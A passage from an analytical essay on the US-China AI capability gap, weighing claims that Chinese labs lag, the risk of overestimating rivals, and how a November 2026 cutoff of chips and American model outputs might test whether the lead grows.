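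A short lag can also matter. Amodei argued that because AI systems can help build better ones, a temporary lead might become lasting. If so, a government has good reason to care whether the gap is two months or seven, and an official who says Chinese labs are behind is reporting a measurement. The statement becomes condescending when the speaker would make it whatever the tests showed. One warning sign is an explanation that fits any result, such as taking a wide gap as proof that the Chinese cannot do the work and a narrow one as proof that they stole it.

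It is also possible to overestimate a rival, as the Americans did over the missile gap. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert complains that "China will assuredly catch us in AI" gets attention because it is a simple story. He thinks the long-term outcome depends more on money than on ability, because labs need revenue to pay for the next round of investment.

A better test of the follower view has just begun. In November 2026, Washington and the American labs moved to cut off Chinese labs' access to smuggled chips, chips rented outside China and the outputs of American models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An illustration in his article shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine. If Chinese labs depend on these sources as heavily as the agencies believe, the lead should grow during 2027, on private tests as well as public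 ones. If it stays the same, either the agencies overstated the dependence or the labs got around the restrictions. If it does grow, it will be hard to tell whether losing the chips or the model outputs mattered more, because the Americans tried to cut off both at once.
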